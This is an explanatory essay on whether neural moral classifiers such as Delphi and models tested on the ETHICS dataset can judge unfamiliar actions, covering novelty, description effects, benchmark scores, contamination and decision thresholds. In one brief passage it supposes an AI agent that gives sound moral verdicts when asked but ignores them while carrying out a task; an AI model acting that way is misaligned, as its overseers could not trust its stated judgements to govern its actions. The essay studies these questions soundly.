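# Can neural classifiers learn to judge new actions morally?

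## What would it take for a classifier to judge a new action?

A moral classifier is a neural network that takes a short description of an action and returns either a probability that people would judge it wrong or a verdict from a small set, such as "wrong", "fine" or "rude". Researchers have built such networks to study patterns in human moral judgement, to make chatbots safer and to keep software agents from harmful moves. The best known is Delphi, which Jiang, Hwang and colleagues trained on 1.7 million judgements from crowdworkers (*Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment*, 2025). Nobody can label every possible action in advance, so a useful classifier has to judge actions that nobody labelled. People disagree about whether its verdicts on those actions follow what matters morally, and understanding the disagreement takes a little machine learning and a few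 distinctions.

### From labelled actions to a probability

Suppose someone writes down four actions and asks people for a verdict on each.

| Described action | Verdict |
|---|---|
| Taking a stranger's umbrella from a café | wrong |
| Reading a flatmate's diary | wrong |
| Returning a lost wallet | not wrong |
| Borrowing a neighbour's ladder after asking | not wrong |

The verdict beside each description is its label. The network is a long chain of arithmetic containing adjustable numbers, called weights. It takes in text coded as numbers and outputs a single number *p* between 0 and 1. At the start the weights are arbitrary, and so is *p*. Training runs through the labelled examples many times, each time comparing *p* with the label and shifting every weight slightly in the direction that would have made the error smaller. A common measure of the error is −ln *p* when the label is "wrong"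 and −ln(1 − *p*) when it is "not wrong". An output of 0.7 gives an error of 0.36 if people called the action wrong and 1.20 if they did not. A confident mistake gives a much larger error, such as 4.6 for an output of 0.99 on an action that people judged not wrong.

The trained network returns 0.7 for a description that was not on the list, "borrowing a neighbour's ladder while she is away". If its probabilities are accurate, people would condemn about seven in ten of the actions that receive this score. The score does not measure how wrong an action is, so a petty rudeness that everybody condemns should score higher than a grave matter on which people are evenly divided.

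To get a verdict from the probability, someone has to choose a threshold above which the system treats an action as wrong. The network gives borrowing the ladder a probability of 0.7, so the system treats it as wrong with a threshold of 0.5 but not with a threshold of 0.8. The labels don't determine the threshold, so whoever uses the system has to choose it based on which mistakes they mind more.

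Four labelled examples alone could not support any of this. In practice, developers first pretrain the network on a large body of text without moral labels, usually by having it predict missing or following words. The text often mentions ladders, neighbours, favours and apologies, so a network that predicts it well has learned a good deal about how these things relate, including that an owner who is away has probably not given permission.

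To find out how well the classifier works, developers keep some of the labelled examples out of training and score the network on them afterwards. The cases in this held-out test were not in its training data, but the same sort of people wrote them about the same sort of situation. A classifier trained on quarrels between flatmates and neighbours may do well on further quarrels of that sort, and then be used in a hospital. Such a difference between the cases a model was trained on and those it is used for is called distribution shift, and under it the held-out score no longer reliably predicts how often the classifier's verdicts will match people's. The philosopher Lazar, in *Are Frontier Models Good at Ethics?*, calls generalisation beyond the training distribution the "Achilles heel" of machine learning, and expects AI systems to encounter cases outside that distribution more often as they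 become more capable and more general.

### Three grades of novelty

Distribution shift is a difference between two sets of cases. A single action can also be new, to very different degrees.

The mildest kind of novelty is rewording, in which new words describe a familiar action. If the training data contain "reading a flatmate's diary" and the classifier is then given "leafing through the private journal of the woman you share a flat with", a person would hardly notice that the question had changed.

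An action can also be new through recombination, when morally relevant features that are each familiar occur together for the first time. (A morally relevant feature is a fact about an action that counts for or against doing it.) Suppose someone reads his flatmate's diary because she has collapsed and he needs to know what she has taken. The labels may include many verdicts on prying and many on helping people in an emergency, but none on prying in order to help. The borrowed ladder is another case, since it combines a neighbourly loan with the missing permission that made taking the umbrella wrong. Jiang and colleagues report a third case from Delphi, whose verdicts were that one may kill a bear to save a child but not to please a child.

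The most novel cases depend on a new consideration, one that played no part in any earlier verdict. For example, a man might post his own DNA results on a public genealogy website, revealing facts about his brother, who never agreed to it. Suppose that in every labelled case about privacy, the secret belonged to one person and somebody else gave it away. Then no verdict depended on the possibility that a fact about oneself might also be a fact about another person.

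This last case may not really be of a different grade. Arguably, privacy is an old concern and the DNA file is only a new occasion for it, which would make the case a recombination. This argument has some merit, because almost any consideration looks familiar if described broadly enough ("it affects someone who did not agree"), and a network's labels don't show how broadly it has generalised. Novelty also depends on the training data, not on human history. People have boiled crabs alive for centuries, but the crab's pain is a new consideration for a classifier whose labels all concern dealings between people, even if its pretraining text discussed animal suffering at length.

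Much of the disagreement about whether classifiers can judge new actions comes from people using "new" for different grades of novelty. Developers who report success on unseen actions have mostly tested rewordings and recombinations of training examples, while critics who doubt that classifiers can judge new actions tend to be thinking of actions that raise new considerations, so both could be right.

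### What a verdict might achieve

Suppose the classifier returns "wrong" for borrowing the ladder while the neighbour is away, and we are inclined to call that a success. Success here might mean several things.

Judging a new action might mean predicting what people would say about it. Classifiers are trained directly to do this, and a held-out test measures how well they do it. Jiang and colleagues say explicitly that Delphi is a model of this kind, and they published their collection of judgements without endorsing them as correct. In *Discerning What Matters*, Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025) illustrate the limits of prediction with an example from arithmetic. A system that perfectly predicted how people answer mathematical questions would also reproduce their common errors, such as the belief that division always makes a number smaller, and nobody would credit it with knowing mathematics.

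A classifier meets a more demanding standard if its verdicts respond to the features that matter, such as the missing permission in the ladder case. But the four labels above fit a cruder rule just as well, that any description containing the word "asking" is fine. A contrast pair, two descriptions that differ in one detail, can show which rule a network is using. One such pair is "borrowing a neighbour's ladder after asking" and "borrowing a neighbour's ladder after asking and being refused". A network that relied on the word "asking" would judge both actions fine. *A roadmap for evaluating moral competence in large language models*, a paper in *Nature*, makes the same distinction between moral performance, which is producing morally appropriate outputs, and moral competence, which is producing them on the basis of morally relevant considerations. The distinction matters for new actions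 in particular, because the crude rule and the good one give the same answers on familiar cases and differ only when the cases change.

A verdict might also be morally correct, which is different from predicting what people would say. If the neighbour would gladly have lent the ladder, borrowing it may not have been wrong, even if seven people in ten would say it was. In a more extreme case, a classifier trained in a town that accepted beating children would predict the town's verdicts very well, but those verdicts would be bad. Philosophers disagree about what makes a moral verdict correct, and many questions may have more than one acceptable answer. *Beyond Verdicts*, by Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, surveyed 69 papers that evaluate the moral abilities of language models and found that 52 of them scored the models against a reference set of verdicts. The paper objects that there is often no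 single right answer to score against where reasonable people can disagree. A high score on such a test is evidence that a model can predict the reference verdicts, but treating it as evidence of correctness requires assuming that the people who supplied those verdicts were right.

None of these achievements amounts to acting well. A classifier only returns a number, and some other part of a system, or a person, has to act on it. Snoswell and colleagues separate the ability to understand moral reasons from the ability to shape one's behaviour by them, and Lazar points out that a person can have either without the other. Someone can know what the right action is and be disinclined to take it, or be hopeless at moral argument and reliably do the decent thing. An AI agent might return excellent verdicts when asked and ignore them while carrying out a task.

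### The act and its description

A classifier receives a sentence about an action, and whoever wrote the sentence chose which details to include. Suppose a man takes a ladder from his neighbour's shed while she is away and uses it to bring down her cat, which has been stuck on her roof since morning. "Taking a ladder from a neighbour's shed while she is away" suggests that he did wrong, while "Rescuing a neighbour's cat from her roof" suggests that he didn't. Both sentences are true and describe the same act. A classifier that scored the first 0.7 for wrongness and the second 0.05 might be predicting well both times, because people given only those sentences would probably answer the same way. If there is an error here, it lies in how the act was described, before the classifier processed the sentence.

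Philosophers call this the problem of relevant descriptions. *Modern moral philosophy and the problem of relevant descriptions* (O'Neill, 2004) takes it from Elizabeth Anscombe, who complained that Kant never saw that a lie could be relevantly described as anything but a lie. In Anscombe's best-known example, a man works a pump that sends poisoned water to a villa where a group of war criminals are staying. One could say that he is moving his arm, filling a cistern, poisoning the people in the villa or killing war criminals. All of these descriptions are accurate, but they differ greatly in ethical significance. On O'Neill's account, settling firmly on one of them doesn't help much, because the others are still true and someone else may find one of those more important.

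A thin description can also excuse an action by leaving out what makes it wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gertrude Elizabeth Margaret Anscombe* recounts how Anscombe opposed an honorary degree for Harry Truman, whom she considered a murderer for the bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki. It also describes how she responded to the defence that Truman had killed nobody and had merely signed a piece of paper. A moral classifier given only the description "signing a piece of paper" would probably judge the action acceptable.

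People do most of this selecting without noticing. In an example from Kilov and colleagues, someone who comes across an injured person in the street attends to the injury and ignores the day of the week and the lighting. When a case is written down, the writer has already done this selecting. Lazar thinks that anyone who has described a real situation in fewer than 500 words has done almost all of it, and the descriptions in the table above are about six words long. Nearly all of the 69 papers on the subject that Snoswell and colleagues surveyed gave models cases in which the morally relevant features already stood out. By their count, only one gave a model a raw stream of information from which it had to extract those features. The scores in this literature therefore mostly measure how well models judge a case after someone else has selected the relevant features.

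Wording also affects the labels, because the people who supply them usually judge from a description. In *Euphemisms modulate the neural processing of norm violations* (Gorodnicheva, Monahhova and colleagues, 2026), 38 people rated short accounts of misconduct from 0 (no violation) to 5 (severe). The key word in each account was either blunt or softened, such as "lie" or "conceal". The blunt versions averaged 4.09 and the softened ones 3.61. This shift is modest and would not have reversed many verdicts, since accounts with no misconduct averaged 0.74. The raters may also have been responding partly to a difference in content, because concealing something is arguably slightly less serious than lying about it. Still, any effect of wording on the people who supply the labels carries over into the training data.

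### The two positions

Defenders of learned moral evaluation hold that people's varied moral verdicts follow patterns, which a network can learn from enough examples and apply to actions nobody has labelled. Jiang and colleagues trace the idea to John Rawls, who proposed in 1951 that a philosopher might look for common patterns in many people's judgements of many cases. On this view, the network learns how the world works during pretraining and then learns from the labels how to judge actions morally. To correct wrong verdicts, defenders would add more and better-chosen examples, and use explicit principles to constrain what the network has learned from the crowd. Jiang and colleagues favour this combination because a model that learns from crowdworkers also learns their prejudices.

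Sceptics doubt that past verdicts are enough to teach a classifier to judge new actions. *A Word on Machine Ethics* (2021), a critique of Delphi, argues that such a model can only approximate the moral judgements of the population it was trained on. Another objection, which concerns cases unlike any in the training data, came up earlier when the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky and the computer scientist Bill Hibbard debated whether machines could learn human values from examples. Many different rules fit every action that people have labelled so far but give different verdicts on the next one. These sceptics argue that when the next action turns on a new consideration, the labels don't determine which of these rules the network should have learned.

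## How are moral classifiers trained, and how do they score on unseen actions?

The sceptics' objection concerns what a classifier can learn from labels, but classifiers also learn from their pretraining text. Around 2020, a group at the Technical University of Darmstadt set out to test how well a network could judge actions morally without any moral labels.

### A moral score from ordinary text

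Many language systems turn a sentence into a long list of numbers, called an embedding, in such a way that sentences with similar meanings get similar lists. If we picture each embedding as an arrow, the cosine of the angle between two arrows measures how alike the sentences are. It is 1 when the arrows point the same way and 0 when they stand at right angles. Schramowski, Turan and colleagues (2020), in *The Moral Choice Machine*, used this to score actions. They embedded a question such as "Should I kill people?" along with a "yes" answer and a "no" answer, and computed

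score = cos(yes, question) − cos(no, question).

They averaged the result over ten phrasings of the question ("Is it okay to…?", "Is it polite to…?") and got a positive number for killing time and a negative one for killing people. The embedding had picked up something about what people approve of from their writing alone. But the signal was weak, and some results were odd. Torturing prisoners came out as something one should do, while pursuing the truth, trusting humans, and both eating meat and being a vegetarian came out as things to avoid.

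A year later the group published a cleaner method in *Large Pre-trained Language Models Contain Human-like Biases* (Schramowski, Turan and colleagues, 2021). They took embeddings from BERT, a language model from Google, for questions about a few good, neutral and bad verbs ("Should I help?", "Should I lie?"), and found the single direction along which these embeddings differed most. They called it the moral direction. A new phrase's score is how far its embedding lies along this direction, rescaled to run from −1 to 1. Killing scored −0.9 and killing time 0.4. To check the scores, the group put the same questions to 29 students and 234 online workers. The scores' correlations with their answers were 0.78 and 0.79, where 1 would be a perfect match. Some scores were still far from people's answers. Helping old people got 0.1, although nearly everyone approved of it, and eating meat got −0.6,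 although the online workers mostly thought it was fine.

This is impressive for a network that nobody had trained on moral verdicts, but the method still relied on the researchers' own moral knowledge. They chose the verbs to span good and bad, and when they used random verbs instead, the correlation with people's answers was moderate at best. So a small amount of human guidance identified which of the many patterns in BERT's embeddings was the moral one.

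Later work suggests that models learn such patterns quickly during pretraining. *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (2026) describes an experiment by Reblitz-Richardson on the open model OLMo-2, in which a simple linear test could detect moral content from the model's first layer onwards and reached its full accuracy early in pretraining. However, the test separated moral text from neutral text, which is much easier than separating right from wrong.

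### The ETHICS dataset

Most developers train moral classifiers on labelled examples, usually by fine-tuning. They start with a pretrained network, add a small final layer that converts the network's internal numbers into one probability, and continue training so that both the old and new weights change. *Aligning AI With Shared Human Values* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) introduced ETHICS, a dataset of more than 130,000 examples in five parts, which many later projects used to fine-tune or test their classifiers.

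| Part | What the model has to decide |
|---|---|
| Commonsense morality | whether the narrator clearly did something wrong |
| Justice | whether a reason for treating someone differently, or a claim to deserve something, is reasonable |
| Deontology | whether an excuse for refusing a request, or a duty attached to a role, is reasonable |
| Virtue | whether a character trait fits what someone did |
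| Utilitarianism | which of two situations is more pleasant for the person in it |

Only the commonsense part matches the task of a moral classifier. The utilitarian part uses ranked pairs of situations instead of the usual labels, since people find it easier to rank two situations than to put a number on either. The network gives each situation a score *U*, and training minimises −ln σ(*U*₁ − *U*₂), where situation 1 is the one people preferred and σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*x*)). The error is 0.13 if the preferred situation scores 2 points higher than the other, and 2.13 if it scores 2 points lower.

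For the short commonsense examples, online workers wrote one scenario in which the narrator does something clearly wrong and another in which the narrator does not, often changing only a few words. Five other workers relabelled each scenario, and the researchers kept it if at least four agreed. The longer examples came from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. The researchers kept posts with at least 100 votes and at least 95% agreement, and they avoided divisive topics such as mercy killing. This selection makes the labels reliable, but it also means that ETHICS scores measure performance on cases where people hardly disagree.

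A network can score well on such a dataset by using irrelevant patterns, such as words that workers tend to use when they write the "wrong" version. To catch this, Hendrycks and colleagues built a second test. They trained two small language models on 80% of the candidate examples, measured their errors on the other 20%, and repeated this with different splits until every example had an error score from models that had not been trained on it. The examples with the largest errors became the Hard Test, and the ordinary test is a sample of the rest.

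| Part (ordinary test / Hard Test, %) | Guessing | Averaged word meanings | BERT-base | RoBERTa-large | ALBERT-xxlarge | GPT-3, not fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commonsense | 50.0 / 50.0 | 62.9 / 44.0 | 86.5 / 48.7 | 90.4 / 63.4 | 85.1 / 59.0 | 73.3 / 66.0 |
| Justice | 6.3 / 6.3 | 10.3 / 6.6 | 26.0 / 7.6 | 56.7 / 38.0 | 59.9 / 38.2 | 15.2 / 11.9 |
| Deontology | 6.3 / 6.3 | 18.2 / 9.7 | 38.8 / 10.3 | 60.3 / 30.8 | 64.1 / 37.2 | 15.9 / 9.5 |
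| Virtue | 8.2 / 8.2 | 8.5 / 8.1 | 33.1 / 8.6 | 53.0 / 25.5 | 64.1 / 37.8 | 18.2 / 9.5 |
| Utilitarianism | 50.0 / 50.0 | 67.9 / 42.6 | 73.4 / 44.9 | 79.5 / 62.9 | 81.9 / 67.4 | 73.7 / 64.8 |

The scores for justice, deontology and virtue are lower than the models' accuracy on single examples. The examples in these parts come in groups, usually of four or five, and a model gets credit only if it classifies the whole group correctly. If ALBERT's errors were independent, its 38.2% on the Justice Hard Test would mean it classified about 79% of single statements correctly (0.79⁴ ≈ 0.39).

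Commonsense scores drop severely from the ordinary test to the Hard Test. RoBERTa falls from 90.4% to 63.4%, and BERT-base scores slightly below chance. Some of this drop is expected because the researchers chose Hard Test examples that close relatives of these models got wrong. Choosing the largest errors also tends to collect mislabelled examples, and the paper describes an extra round of label checking only for the ordinary test. GPT-3, which was given a handful of worked examples in its prompt and was not fine-tuned on ETHICS, lost only seven points and scored higher than every fine-tuned model on the commonsense Hard Test. I think a fair part of the fine-tuned models' lead on the ordinary test came from learning the habits of the people who wrote the examples.

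Neither test contains very novel actions, because both drew on the same workers and the same forum as the training examples. An unseen item is typically a rewording or modest recombination of familiar ones. The Hard Test is harder because it offers classifiers fewer shortcuts, though its actions are no more unusual than those in the ordinary test.

### Delphi

Jiang and colleagues trained Delphi the same way but with far more data. They started from UNICORN, a version of Google's language model T5 with 11 billion parameters (weights), which some of them had earlier helped train on common-sense questions. They reasoned that moral verdicts often depend on plain facts. For instance, a model needs to know what electric sockets do to judge whether one may ask a child to touch one with a coin. They then fine-tuned UNICORN for about three days on the Commonsense Norm Bank, their collection of 1.7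 million judgements.

Most of the Norm Bank came from Social Chemistry, an earlier collection of everyday situations. ETHICS contributed about 21,000 items, and two other collections supplied short stories and biased social-media posts. The researchers created more examples by adding contexts to actions, turning statements into questions and reversing judgements. Delphi returns a class (good, discretionary or bad) and a short phrase such as "it's rude".

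Jiang and colleagues report that Delphi was 92.8% accurate on 1,000 held-out items from the Norm Bank. Human annotators decided whether each answer was acceptable, which is a slightly easier test than matching a stored label. GPT-3 scored 60.2% with no examples in its prompt and 82.8% with some, and GPT-4 scored 79.5% with none. These gaps are partly evidence that models need explicit moral teaching, as Jiang and colleagues argue, but Delphi had also been trained on over a million examples of how the Norm Bank's annotators distinguish "rude" from "okay", while GPT-4 had to infer their convention without examples.

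Delphi also needed surprisingly little data. Trained on 0.1% of the examples, fewer than 2,000 judgements, it scored 86.9% on the automatic version of the test, compared with 93.2% when trained on the full set. Two thousand judgements can't cover everyday morality, so most of what Delphi used on new items must have come from pretraining. The labels specified which parts of that pretrained knowledge counted as an answer, much as the chosen verbs did for the moral direction.

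The kind of training example mattered as well as the number. When the researchers trained Delphi on simple actions alone ("speaking"), it scored 87.1%. When they mixed in compound ones ("speaking loudly in a library"), it scored 89.7%, even though the mixed training set was one-seventh the size. The network apparently learns from the compound examples that context can change a verdict.

#### Bears, bosses and telephones

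The 92.8% mostly reflects performance on rewordings and mild recombinations, since the Norm Bank holds so many variants of similar situations. To test Delphi on less familiar cases, Jiang and colleagues wrote 259 situations by adding context to simple actions. Delphi's accuracy on these was 16.1% higher than GPT-3's. The added context always moved Delphi's verdicts in the same direction as people's, but agreement fell to 74.5% when the size of the move had to match too. In about a quarter of cases, Delphi's verdict moved too much or too little, which can leave it on the wrong side of a threshold.

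Delphi condemned killing a bear when no reason was given, allowed it to save a child but not to please one, and condemned exploding a nuclear bomb to save one's child. Weighing the reason for an act against its harm would produce these four verdicts, but so would a much simpler procedure that gives each phrase a fixed number of points, adds them up and calls any negative total wrong. If killing a bear gets −2, saving a child +3, pleasing a child +1 and exploding a nuclear bomb −9, the totals are −2, +1, −1 and −6, which match Delphi's answers. This procedure ignores whether one thing is done for the sake of another, so it would also excuse someone who saved a child and then killed a bear for fun.

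Other examples rule this crude procedure out. Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2021), in *Can Machines Learn Morality?*, the preprint that introduced Delphi, list these verdicts on ignoring a phone call:

| Whose call | During working hours | Outside working hours |
|---|---|---|
| A friend's | okay | rude |
| My boss's | wrong | okay |

Giving each phrase a fixed number of points cannot produce this table, because the top row requires "during working hours" to score higher than "outside working hours", and the bottom row requires the opposite. Delphi must be using the combination, as a person would. It also rated mowing the lawn late at night as fine if the neighbours could not hear it, so one context cancelled the effect of another. The researchers chose which examples to print, but these are real recombinations, and the result on all 259 situations suggests that they are not flukes.

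None of the 259 situations clearly depends on a consideration that is new to the Norm Bank, where noise, courtesy, danger and theft all appear many times. The Norm Bank contains 1.7 million judgements, and it is hard to think of an everyday consideration that none of them covers. A proper test would therefore have to remove one on purpose, for example by deleting every judgement that depends on an animal's pain and then asking about boiling crabs. The claims for Delphi became more modest over time. The 2021 preprint claims strong generalisation to "novel ethical situations", while the 2025 journal version claims better generalisation than off-the-shelf language models.

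#### Where Delphi failed

The public put over four million queries to an online demonstration of Delphi, and many people tried to provoke bad answers. Jiang and colleagues write that Delphi can make mistakes people rarely make on unusual queries, such as "performing genocide if it creates jobs." They note that the Norm Bank contained too few cases in which an atrocity is paired with a benefit.

I find this failure more telling than the successes because mass killing and employment are both familiar considerations, and only their combination is unusual. Hardly anyone would think to weigh one against the other, so hardly anyone had written down such a case for a crowdworker to judge. Delphi could evidently handle a wide range of new combinations. It coped with features that people do combine, like work and phone calls, but became unreliable when the combination was bizarre.

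Delphi's verdicts reflected some local customs but not others. It judged greeting someone with a kiss on the cheek "normal" for France and "rude" for Vietnam, but it also judged eating with the left hand "normal" in India, where many people find it offensive. Its annotators were mostly educated white Americans. Its answers on a separate human rights test showed prejudices against some groups of people.

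Jiang and colleagues tried two remedies. They collected corrections for 78,131 queries from the online demonstration and retrained the model with this additional data. They also tried a hybrid system that adds rules and a consistency check to Delphi. The system processes a sentence such as "shooting a bear to save your child" in four steps.

1. GPT-3 paraphrases the sentence, and a parser splits it into parts ("shooting a bear", "save your child"). Delphi gives a verdict on the original, on each paraphrase and on each part.
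2. A second model, COMET, predicts what usually surrounds such an event, for instance that the person wanted protection or needed a gun. The system searches these predictions for words connected with ten moral principles taken from the philosopher Bernard Gert, such as not killing, not causing pain and not deceiving. Rules built on the principles produce further verdicts.
3. The system marks every pair of verdicts that contradict each other.
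4. It keeps the set of verdicts with the best total score and takes a majority vote among them.

In the last step, the system chooses which verdicts to keep by maximizing a score. Each verdict kept adds its weight, which is 3 for Delphi's verdicts on the whole sentence or a paraphrase and 1 for any other. Each contradiction removed, by dropping at least one of the two verdicts, adds 1 more. Suppose that Delphi returns "fine" for a whole sentence and four verdicts of weight 1 contradict it. Keeping all five scores 3 + 4 = 7. Dropping the four also scores 7, with 3 for the remaining verdict and 4 for the contradictions removed. Dropping the "fine" verdict scores 4 + 4 = 8, so the system drops it and uses the other four.

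The hybrid was 3.7% more accurate than Delphi alone on a set of morally charged queries that had been difficult for Delphi, and 2.0% less accurate on ordinary Norm Bank items. That is a small gain for so much added complexity, but one can see from the hybrid's graph of verdicts why it reached a conclusion, which nobody can do with Delphi. The design also suits the genocide query well, because the system has to judge "genocide" separately from the jobs. I doubt that it could do much about a new consideration, because it can only respond to what Delphi has learned to detect or what one of the ten principles mentions, and somebody had to choose those principles beforehand.

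### GPT-4 and later models

By 2023 general-purpose chatbots could take these tests without fine-tuning. Rodionov, Goertzel and Goertzel (2023), in *An Evaluation of GPT-4 on the ETHICS Dataset*, tested GPT-4 on 50 to 100 examples from each part of the Hard Test. It scored 86% on commonsense morality, compared with 59% for ALBERT and 69% for Delphi. On justice it classified 86% of the groups of four without a mistake, which works out to 96% of single statements.

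In this study, GPT-4 reached its 86% on justice only when the prompt included the 50 labelled examples most similar to the question. With 50 random examples it got 77%, and with three it got about 70%. So even a very capable model did better with close precedents, which an action unlike any earlier one lacks. On the short commonsense stories, GPT-4 scored 95% when the researchers asked whether the action was acceptable and 78% when they asked whether the story's author did the right thing. I suspect the wording of the question caused this gap, rather than moral confusion, because ETHICS sorts actions into clearly wrong and not clearly wrong. Painting a room red is acceptable without being "the right thing" in any interesting sense.

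Scores did not rise steadily in 2025 and 2026. *Understanding Moral Reasoning Trajectories in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that GPT-5 got 98.8% on 400 items from Moral Stories, one of the collections behind the Norm Bank, but only 67.4% on 400 items from ETHICS. On the virtue questions, GPT-5 and two open models, a Llama and a Qwen, all scored below the 88.3% that a program could get by always giving the more common answer. The labels are probably too narrow, since it is hard to believe that GPT-5 understands character worse than such a program. One ETHICS item offers "delicate", "boastful", "modest", "tough" and "apathetic" as traits for James, who likes to hold tea parties with his dolls, and a sensible reader might well accept more than one of them.

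Translation is a form of rewording, and it makes scores vary even more. *One Model, Many Morals* (2025) tested models on ETHICS in six languages using F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that counts both false alarms and misses. On one part of the dataset, the open model Qwen3.5-27B scored 0.93 in English and 0.13 in Hindi, but on another part it scored 0.87 in English and 0.93 in Hindi. A score of 0.13 on a two-way choice is far below guessing, so the model was probably mixing up the answer labels rather than misjudging the actions. Even so, the classifier would be useless to a developer who relied on those Hindi verdicts.

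Fine-tuned classifiers have also improved. Mahadi, Safwan and colleagues (2025), in *Ethic-BERT*, fine-tuned BERT more thoroughly on four of the five parts, leaving out utilitarianism. They report an average of 82.32% on the ordinary test and an improvement of 15.28% on the Hard Test. But fine-tuned classifiers may lose their advantage over large general models when the test data differs from the training data. *The Moral Gap of Large Language Models* (2025) studied a related task, detecting whether a Reddit comment raises a moral concern such as care or authority. For care, a BERT model fine-tuned on comments from the same collection got an F1 of 0.71. A BERT model trained on different data got 0.62, about the same as Claude Sonnet 4, which got 0.61 without fine-tuning for the task.

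*Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models* (2026) provides evidence of how much moral judgment comes from pretraining. It had a pretrained model settle on a set of answers that fit well with one another, without using human labels. This raised the open model Mistral-7B's score on commonsense morality from 67% to 96%, but its score on utilitarian comparisons rose only from 49% to 60%.

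### When the test is in the training data

Another possible explanation for the 96% is contamination, meaning that the model may have remembered answers from its training data. ETHICS has been publicly available online, answers included, since 2020, and developers pretrain their models on much of the public internet. Rodionov and colleagues said they could not rule out contamination for GPT-4.

If a model remembers a fraction *c* of the test and gets a fraction *a* of the remaining items right, its score is *c* + (1 − *c*)*a*. A model that would get 80% on fresh items but remembers a quarter of the test will score 85%. The remembered items are no longer unseen actions, and the total score doesn't show which ones they are. Contamination inflates weaker models' scores more. Remembering the same quarter adds 12.5 points for a model that guesses on two-way questions (*a* = 0.5), compared with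 5 points for the model above.

In *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?*, Reddy M and Karmakar (2026) looked for contamination in MMLU, a general-knowledge test that includes questions about moral scenarios. They searched the web for 513 of its questions and found 13.8% of them alongside the correct answer. They also had GPT-4o rewrite 100 questions to describe key items indirectly instead of naming them. Average accuracy across six models fell from 61.5% to 41.6% on the moral scenarios, one of the two largest drops among the six subjects.

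The drop looks bad, though I would not put much weight on its exact size. The test had only about 17 moral-scenario questions, and describing a question indirectly can make it harder even for someone who has never seen the original, or change its answer. In a third experiment, the researchers found signs of memorisation in 72.5% of questions. That figure is probably too high, because they counted a question as memorised if a model could fill in one missing word, which a good language model can often do from context. The drop is still a warning, because a model that had learned the moral point of a scenario should have scored almost as well when only the wording changed.

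However, contamination cannot account for all the high scores. If GPT-5 had memorised ETHICS, it should have scored higher than 67.4%. *JETHICS* (2025), a Japanese counterpart to ETHICS, was published a year after GPT-4o came out, although one of its parts builds on a collection from 2023. GPT-4o still scored above 90% on its commonsense and utilitarian questions. It scored 44.5% on the virtue questions, but a model must classify all five items in a group correctly to get credit, so 85% accuracy on single items would be enough for that score.

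## What does a probability threshold do with an unfamiliar action?

Accuracy counts every mistake equally, but someone who uses a moral classifier, for instance to veto a software agent's actions, needs to weigh mistakes differently, because allowing a cruel action is worse than blocking a harmless one. The usual solution is to choose a probability threshold that reflects how bad each kind of mistake is, then keep it fixed. A sound argument supports doing this for familiar actions, but it depends on conditions that may not hold for an unfamiliar one.

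### From a raw score to a verdict

The last layer of a moral classifier produces a raw score *z*, which can be any real number. The network converts it to a probability with the function *p* = 1/(1 + e^(−*z*)). A raw score of 0 gives 0.5, a score of 0.85 gives 0.70, and a score of 5 gives 0.993.

What *p* means depends on the labels used in training. Suppose 70% of people condemn borrowing the ladder while the neighbour is away, and each copy of the case in the training data carries one person's verdict. The network's average error on this case is −0.7 ln *p* − 0.3 ln(1 − *p*), which is smallest when *p* = 0.7, so the best output is the share of people who condemn the action. If the developers keep only the majority's verdict, every copy is labelled "wrong" and the best output is 1. *p* then estimates whether most people would condemn the action, not what share would. *Temperature Scaling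 Is Not Enough* (2026) draws the same distinction between datasets that keep one label per item and datasets that keep all the answers.

Now suppose an agent proposes an action, and the system has to block it or allow it. Let *C*_false be the cost of blocking a harmless act and *C*_miss the cost of allowing a wrong one, and let correct decisions cost nothing. Then

expected cost of blocking = (1 − *p*) × *C*_false

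expected cost of allowing = *p* × *C*_miss.

Blocking is cheaper when (1 − *p*) × *C*_false is less than *p* × *C*_miss. Adding *p* × *C*_false to both sides and dividing by the sum of the two costs gives the rule: block when

*p* > *C*_false / (*C*_false + *C*_miss).

This is a special case of a general principle in Elkan's *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (2001), that a classifier should give the answer with the lowest expected cost.

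If allowing a wrong act is four times as bad as blocking a harmless one, the system should block any act whose probability of being wrong is above 1/(1 + 4) = 0.2. Borrowing the ladder has a probability of 0.7, so the system should block it. Blocking has an expected loss of 0.3, compared with 2.8 for allowing. If blocking a harmless act is instead nine times as bad as allowing a wrong one, the threshold rises to 0.9 and the system should let the borrower go ahead.

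According to the documentation for scikit-learn, a widely used machine-learning library, this rule requires a calibrated model, meaning one whose probabilities match actual frequencies, and data that are representative and plentiful. By definition, the data are not representative of an action that depends on a new consideration.

### The cost of a miss

The rule also assumes that *C*_miss is known, but *p* gives no information about it. For example, needlessly blocking either of two actions might incur a loss of 1.

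| Action | *p* | Cost of allowing it if it is wrong | Expected cost of allowing | Expected cost of blocking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jumping the queue for coffee | 0.95 | 0.02 | 0.019 | 0.05 |
| Propping open a fire door on a warm night | 0.20 | 100 | 20 | 0.8 |

The system should allow the queue-jumping, which nearly everyone condemns, and block the fire-door action, which most people wouldn't mind. A threshold of 0.5 gets both decisions wrong, and no other single threshold gets both right, because the action that should be blocked has the lower probability of being condemned.

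For familiar actions, a developer can set a separate threshold for each category, such as fire safety. An unfamiliar action has no such category. To set its threshold, the developer would need to know how bad the action would be if it were wrong, which is a large part of what a moral classifier is wanted for.

Philosophers of science call this problem inductive risk, the risk that comes with accepting or rejecting a claim on incomplete evidence. Silk (2021), in *Who Is Accountable for Inductive Risk in AI?*, traces it to Richard Rudner, who argued in 1953 that how sure a scientist needs to be depends on how serious a mistake would be. A doctor may reasonably need less evidence to conclude that a patient has cancer than to conclude that she doesn't. Silk points out that training can weight all errors equally or some more heavily than others, and that whoever chooses the weights is making a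 moral judgement.

That may be too hasty a claim about the training itself. The error measure above treats mistakes evenly so that *p* matches the share of people who condemn an action, which doesn't depend on how bad anyone thinks each mistake is. Sterkenburg (2025), in *Values in machine learning*, argues more generally that some arguments that learning algorithms are value-laden overlook the purely epistemic reasons behind their design, though he grants that other values come in when people put those reasons into practice. A developer could publish *p* alone and leave the threshold to each user. The user would then have to make the moral judgement about how bad each kind of mistake is, and may know the setting better than the developer but knows no more about a kind of wrong that nobody has met before.

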